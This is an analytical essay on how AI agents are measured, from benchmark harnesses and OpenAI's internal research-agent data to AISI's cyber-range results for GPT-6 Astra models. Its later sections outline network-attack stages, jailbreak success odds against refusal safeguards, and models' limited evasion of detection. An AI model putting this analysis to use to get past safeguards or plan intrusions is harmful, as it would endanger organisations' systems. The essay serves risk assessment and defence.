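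OpenAI had already found that two settings improved the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, on the same benchmark. One keeps the model's reasoning from earlier steps, and the other turns on compaction, which condenses old material to make room for new. Both help in a long puzzle because a model that loses its earlier findings has to work out the rules again.

The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, and the higher one is closer to what a customer could get with OpenAI's features. Comparing one company's 99.9% with another's score in the standard harness makes a difference in software look like a difference between models.

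On ShellBench, changing the harness even reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. UA.News reports that the choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, but that the harness made more difference for stronger models. If that pattern continues, published scores that don't name the harness will become less informative as models improve.

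### Missing context, and METR's trials with programmers

Test designers usually write down everything an agent needs to know, but at work much of it is in old messages or in somebody's head. In 79.5% of cases on ShellBench, agents failed to allow for a child who had to be picked up from school, something a parent would hardly need to be reminded of.

Programmers who have worked on the same project for years also know many things that nobody has written down. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 such developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

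METR thought the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' many unwritten requirements probably contributed to the slowdown. The finding applies to early-2025 tools and isn't evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because much of the evidence about AI at work consists of people's estimates of how much it helps them.

METR's follow-up suggests that more recent models do speed developers up materially, but METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. The remaining tasks were those on which AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw results suggested.

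Timing work also became harder because many developers now run several agents at once on different tasks. If a developer starts four jobs at nine o'clock and finishes them all at noon, each job took three hours by the clock but less than an hour of the developer's attention. METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

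AI companies can observe their agents on real tasks without running a trial. OpenAI published such results on 6 September and 18 November 2026. In September, it reported that it had built an "automated research intern", its name for a system that can do clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled person several days.

For the September report, OpenAI took a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose for tasks of each estimated length. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so a count of successes alone would have made the agents look much more independent than they were.

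The November report used an updated method and gave separate figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated to take four to eight hours.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The rates below combine figures from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

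| Task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates also vary across broader categories. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Writing code for a working system has the lowest rate in the table, even though reinforcement learning is supposed to improve coding most. A change to a system that many people depend on has to fit with all of its other parts, whereas a benchmark problem can usually be solved on its own.

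These differences make the trend hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Suppose researchers first divided their requests equally between monitoring and code for running models. At the rates in the table, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring later made up 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could instead hide some of the agents' improvement.

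How success is judged adds more uncertainty. A classifier can accept work that looks finished but contains an error, and TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can need substantial correction. Leaving out messy tasks with no clear result could also raise the success rate, since those tasks are more likely to have gone badly.

### How much staff value the agents and who has the ideas

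OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily despite these failures. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). None of these figures measures the quality of the work, and part of the increase in dollar value may come from a switch to more expensive models.

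OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power to one question and 40% of its staff to another. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. These were hypothetical choices, and METR's trial showed how badly people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. But a modest misjudgement would not explain such lopsided answers.

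A tool that often fails can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose that an agent completes 46% of tasks that would take a researcher three hours, and that checking each result takes 20 minutes. On average, each task handed to the agent saves 0.46 × 180 − 20, or about 63 minutes. The saving disappears if each failure also takes two hours to clean up, because that adds an average of 0.54 × 120, or about 65 minutes, per task. How much the agent helps therefore depends on how long its failures take to deal with, which a success rate doesn't measure.

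OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

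Several interviewees criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop", their term for poor work that needs close review. One nevertheless had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The interviewees were a small group recalling their own work, so their accounts can't show what share of the ideas came from AI. Still, a benchmark that supplies a well-defined problem doesn't test whether an agent can choose one, and in September OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

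### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that such data discredit the best-known forecasts. He calculates that, on real work, agents complete tasks with 80% success at a length of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam concludes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high, and that the gap is growing.

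Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. Naam estimated both numbers, which METR did not measure, by extending a rule of thumb to newer models: the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Against that figure, the gap is 15-fold for OpenAI and about 27-fold for Google. The true gap is probably larger, because Mythos Preview is older than the models the two companies were using, but the multiple of 33 is less certain than it looks.

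Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, which makes the gap smaller than in the raw data. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, or one that fails because a tool is broken. If one request in ten cannot be completed, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which is a stricter standard than METR's. Naam reports that the uncertainty in his adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

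The most important objection is that METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, whereas a specialist who knows the code may finish the same job much faster. Naam accepts that the difference may be as much as tenfold. A nine-hour METR task could then take an OpenAI researcher less than one hour, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. If horizons double every four months, this would reduce the delay from 20 months to about seven. Tenfold is the upper end of the estimates, so the remaining gap is probably between threefold and 33-fold.

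A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, so Naam's argument that progress is slow depends mostly on his claim that the gap is growing. OpenAI's four headline percentages allow a rough test of that claim. The test assumes that success falls with task length along the logistic curve that METR uses. It also assumes that typical tasks in the two groups take 170 and 339 minutes, the geometric midpoints of two to four and four to eight hours. In October, the log-odds of success were ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16, for the shorter group and ln(0.35/0.65), or −0.62, for the longer one. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.46.

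Success reaches 50% where the log-odds are zero. That is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35 doublings below 170 minutes, which gives 133 minutes. An 80% success rate needs log-odds of 1.39 and so a task about three doublings shorter still, or 16 minutes. The same calculation for March completes the comparison:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
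| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the agents' horizon on real work grew almost as fast as recent horizons on METR's chart, but at 80% it hardly grew. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since only his includes an adjustment. The calculation is crude because it uses two groups of tasks and extends the curve far below two hours to estimate the 80% horizon. The changing mix of tasks affects both rows.

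Naam's claim of a growing gap therefore seems to depend on the 80% standard. That standard is reasonable for work that nobody will check, and his comparison is a good reason not to assume that a manager can safely hand over jobs as long as the benchmark horizon. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI progress is slow, because the agents roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

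Naam acknowledges that METR understood the difference between expert and generalist times, and that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. An earlier essay, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, offers another reply, arguing that for now the better way to speed up AI research is to combine people and AI systems so that researchers get results back sooner. An agent that needs one correction every hour would do badly in Naam's comparison but could still save its user most of a day. So even if Naam's numbers are right and AI systems have a short horizon for unsupervised work, the systems could still greatly speed up a team that supervises them.

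### More code and somewhat more software

Studies of output count what programmers produce, which avoids the problem of judging individual tasks. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) associated AI use with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. But a pull request may be large or trivial, and a programmer with an agent can easily split the same work into more of them.

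Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

A standard formula shows how a large gain in coding can turn into a small gain in releases. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding *s* times faster while the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

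1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

A 180% increase corresponds to *s* = 2.8. If coding is about 36% of the work, the formula then gives a 1.3-fold increase in releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases only about 1.6-fold unless the testing, design and decisions that make up the other 64% also sped up. The 180% is the top of a range and may not describe the same programmers as the 30%, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of *f*. The same pattern could also arise if the extra code is less valuable than the code people wrote before.

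OpenAI expects a similar limit on its own research. Its researchers write more code, and in August 2026 they ran a record number of experiments per person, though the company's computing power had also grown. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and limit the overall pace.

### When tests understate ability

A test can also miss abilities that a model has. GPT-6 Astra scored more than 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness than with better support, so someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the system that OpenAI could already run. ShellBench may also understate what models can do, because it did not test the companies' own consumer products, which may work better than the harnesses it used.

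Small budgets have the same effect. Evaluators limit how long an agent may run and how many attempts it gets, partly to save money. Heavy users have much looser limits. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least 16 agents at once at their daily peak, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The gain is smaller in practice because a model tends to fail the same task repeatedly. Retrying also helps only someone who can tell which attempt worked. A researcher may not know which of ten plausible analyses is right, but an intruder knows at once whether a password has opened the server. An 80% success standard is therefore too strict for judging danger from hacking, because an attacker who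 can retry unnoticed may need only one success in many attempts.

Safeguards can hide ability even more completely. A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero on that task whether or not it could have written one, so the score is little evidence of what an attacker could do with the model after bypassing the safeguards.

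## Hacking ability in controlled tests

An attack on a company's network usually has four stages. The attacker finds a way in, perhaps through a flaw in a server reachable from the internet, gains more rights than an ordinary user has, moves from machine to machine, and reaches a goal such as a research archive or an administrator's account. They have to avoid notice throughout, because a security team that spots them can shut them out.

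No single kind of test covers all of this. Capture-the-flag puzzles test individual skills that an attacker needs at different stages. Exploit benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, a skill that helps mainly with breaking in and gaining privileges. Cyber ranges link the stages together, but they usually start with the attacker already connected to the network and rarely include anyone trying to stop the attack.

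### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove the attack worked. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark from Stanford researchers, collected 40 such puzzles from professional competitions. Without hints, the best models of the time solved only puzzles that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes.

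In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easiest challenges and matched the 403 human teams on them, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The human teams were still far ahead on the final challenges, which took several steps.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own set of puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The newer model was specialised for coding, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from three months of general progress.

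The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before release, uses harder puzzles. On its most difficult set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% in April 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish one task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

The player knows that there is a way in, as in most simulated networks, while someone attacking a well-maintained server may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

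### Turning known flaws into attacks

Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from more than 1,500 past flaws in open-source projects. An AI agent gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, without giving the attacker control of it.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build a complete working exploit for a flaw it has been given, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model scored 100%. The security company MindFort describes the benchmark as 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. With so small a sample, Astra's true success rate could be as low as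 86%, since a model with that rate would still score 100% about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the 20 were a random sample of such flaws and that Astra had one attempt at each.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym. Astra may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, because security researchers often publish explanations of a flaw, and sometimes working exploits, after the maker has fixed it. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the 39% is a better guide to the danger than the 100%, because many computers still lack the fixes for recent flaws. It is also high enough to matter, because an attacker needs an exploit for only one flaw that the target has not fixed.

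*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results on tasks that each test a single skill. Astra averaged 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, against 94%. In avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The lack of progress in avoiding detection deserves as much attention as the perfect scores because most other tests leave out this skill.

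### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI measures the pace of progress with a cyber time horizon, which works like METR's except that all the tasks concern security. AISI focuses mainly on the horizon at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

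Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, so AISI could tell they were ahead of the trend but not by how much. In May it said their results might be an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, the models would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But 2.5 million tokens is very little for a serious attack. In AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a whole network, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6.

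A separate study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, found that the token limit greatly affected results. It estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. Rerunning the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised the horizon to 10.5 hours. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's estimated rate. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, since retrying only failed tasks cannot lower the score. However, an attacker could also retry failed tasks.

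AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, this study's 5.7 and METR's recent figures for software tasks are similar, which suggests that hacking ability has been growing at about the same pace as software ability in general. This is plausible because finding a flaw in a program and fixing one require much of the same knowledge. But AISI's estimate only covers models up to early 2026. Since then, its evidence has come mainly from cyber ranges, which show whether a model has passed a threshold but not how fast models are improving.

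### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder. The attacker starts with access to the network. AISI notes that the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can try things that would quickly give away a real intruder.

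In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer Mythos also finished "Cooling Tower", a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

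The increase from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If two models each had about a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would differ by 3 or more about a quarter of the time. The earlier change, from models that never finished to one that sometimes did, is stronger evidence of improvement.

A long chain of steps can make steady progress look sudden. If an agent has to complete all 32 steps and has the same independent chance of success at each, then at 90% per step it would finish 3% of its attempts, at 96% it would finish 27%, and at 98% it would finish 52%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore take a model from almost never finishing a range to finishing it half the time, and a model that fails every attempt may not be far from succeeding. These percentages are only an illustration, because real agents can often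 retry a failed step.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has a weakness that AISI built in for models to find. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped to review the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

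The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for corporate, management and research work. The network encrypts or signs internal traffic, reserves one workstation for the administrators' most powerful accounts, and runs automated protection against malicious software. AISI gave each model a machine connected to the network but no passwords, and told it only its goal, which was to obtain a secret derived from the password of the research network's main administrator. The secret would give the model control of the Windows systems in that network.

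AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the most detailed account of the costs and conditions.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
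| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A problem with AISI's computers, unrelated to the attack, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of that model from 10 to 13 November.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still exceeded them, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes. The people who had built the test and knew its defences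 underestimated the models even after these corrections, which is good evidence against assuming that expert forecasts of AI hacking overstate the models' abilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The gap is striking because Sol had done well on other tests. In an earlier AISI comparison, it achieved the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It was also only moderately behind Astra on Irregular's tests of single skills. Small gains in reliability, multiplied over many steps, could explain some of the gap on Zero Energy.

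AISI's account suggests that the Astra models also worked differently from earlier models. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A model that can do original security research may be able to break into a network whose known weaknesses have all been fixed, which a model limited to known methods could not do. The strong version of the hacking claim depends on this ability to do original research.

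The perfect scores all come from one network, Zero Energy. If each run had the same independent chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs would put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network above 78% with 95% confidence. But the scores can't be used to estimate what share of other hardened networks it could break into. To measure that, AISI would have to test a model on several different networks, which is difficult because each takes months to build.

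### How much the conditions helped the models

AISI misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services from the start without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI's own review missed the error. In a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. The result is therefore evidence about the models' ability to gain privileges, move through a network and reach a goal, but it provides little evidence about their ability to break in from outside.

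The result still has value despite the error, because attackers often get inside a company by tricking an employee, and an employee's password would have given the models more access than the error did. But Zero Energy was also meant to test the defences that keep intruders out, and a company that keeps them out altogether doesn't need to stop them later. AISI plans to fix the error and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

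Some of the network's protections were missing or out of date. AISI turned off some Windows security features, including one that isolates passwords from the rest of the system, because they did not work well with the software that simulated the machines. The models were looking for a password secret, so this protection might have slowed them down, though the test does not show by how much. The software updates also dated from before September 2026, at least two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many real organisations are further behind than that, but a well-run bank might not be.

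The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to respond, though its fastest run would fit into a single night. Irregular's flat evasion scores are the closest available evidence on whether the models could stay hidden, and they give little reason to think this skill improved along with the others.

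The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. AISI notes that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. It is unclear whether these differences helped or hindered the models. A large network takes longer to explore and has services that AISI did not test. But real users make mistakes, and forgotten systems often have known flaws, so a typical company probably offers attackers more openings than Zero Energy did.

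The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or an expert guiding the agent could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The description is fair for the models' skill on a network like this one, since tests with limited support understate ability for the reasons given in the previous section. But the models might do worse against a real company, where a good security team might stop most attacks by a model that succeeds every time on an unmonitored network.

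### The NCSC's reading for real organisations

The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He called the result a significant step up. But he wrote that it did not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", and that it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

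Haigh's estimate for ordinary organisations is more worrying. He thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks on their own. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that the organisations most at risk are those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two government-backed security standards. Haigh's judgement draws on knowledge that AISI's test couldn't supply, because the NCSC sees inside many organisations and noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It is still a judgement, and Haigh didn't say how large the proportion was.

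The NCSC also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only those who respond in time. Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and to install security updates within hours rather than days. He acknowledged that the advice was not new. Following it would leave fewer openings for human attackers as well as AI systems, so the advice is useful even if Zero Energy predicts real attacks poorly.

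The low cost also matters more for ordinary organisations than for the best-defended ones. A criminal who wants to attack hundreds of ordinary companies usually can't afford human experts, whereas a state trying to break into one ministry already could. An AI system that costs about $11 an hour, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its median run, would remove that constraint for the criminal. At $168 per success, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's.

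### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the safeguards

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties dangerous abilities to required protections. A model at the "High" level could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier models High, and it rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the level above.

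OpenAI says a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second way well, since the models received a goal and devised the attack themselves.

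Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets seems to conflict with this. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" covers a wide range of defenses. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but lacked some protections and had no defenders, while Irregular's hardest targets may have been better protected. OpenAI doesn't define how well defended a target must be. A Critical rating therefore doesn't show that a model can break into every system, though it is a good reason for OpenAI to restrict the model.

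AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, but customers get them with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But one success would not be enough for an attack like the one on Zero Energy, which took many hours of continuous work. The attacker would have to keep getting past the refusals throughout, while OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. The safeguards probably work well against casual misuse. They are much less reliable against a patient attacker with many accounts, and they offer no protection against someone who steals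 the model itself.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Such safeguards work only while a company controls access to its model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can then remove its refusals through further training, and the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model. AISI's test without safeguards is therefore close to the conditions an attacker using an open-weight model would have.

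AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, putting it four to five months behind. In 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a similar lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model.

The lag is longer for attacks on whole networks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5. Narrow tasks therefore understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier in the work that matters most to an attacker. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

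Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and concludes that open-weight models will probably become about as capable as the Astra models during 2027. That lag would end between January and March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, or between March and May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November. The gap is wider on cyber ranges, so a date later in 2027 is more plausible. Even so, organisations may have less than a year before attackers can run such a model on their own hardware, and many take longer than that to replace an old system.

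## Hacking of real systems

A cyber range can't show how well an AI system does against software whose flaws nobody has found yet, or against people who notice an intruder and respond. Since 2025, researchers and companies have used AI to search widely used software for flaws and to test a university's live network, and criminals and spies have used it in real attacks.

### Flaws in widely used software

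The American defence research agency DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and fix flaws in real C and Java projects. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in open-source code so they could mark the results.

The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Another DARPA account gives 86% and 68%, which would fit the same counts if the organisers had reduced the number of planted flaws to 63. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

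The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java ones. They fixed 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, CyberScoop reported. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

DARPA's average cost of $152 is for one successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or writing a fix, and several teams could succeed at the same task. The teams spent $359,000 in all and found 72 different flaws. That is about $5,000 per flaw, which is still cheap compared with the largest rewards companies pay for reporting flaws.

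Google said in August 2025 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in widely used software. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it to the maintainers. Google withheld the details, including how severe the flaws were, while the maintainers worked on fixes.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software. Within a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of that total, because the partners keep details private until users have had time to install fixes. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

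| Open-source scan, May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 |
| High or critical in the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| High or critical in the checkers' view | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed, out of those 530 | 75 |

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security-focused cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker pass off a fake bank website as genuine. Finding a serious new flaw in such software is much stronger evidence of skill than finding one in a neglected hobby project.

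In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked the public record after almost five months. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and its public ledger listed 2,736 of them. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the listed findings, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher count of 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

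Anthropic says that over 91% of the findings it has checked are real. Withdrawals make up about 10% of the findings it has reported to maintainers, which is compatible with that figure, though this share will rise if maintainers reject more of the roughly 2,100 reports still open. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim because the ledger contains more withdrawals than fixes, but a maintainer can reject a bad report in an afternoon, while fixing a real flaw takes two weeks on average, so rejections will be overrepresented among the early outcomes.

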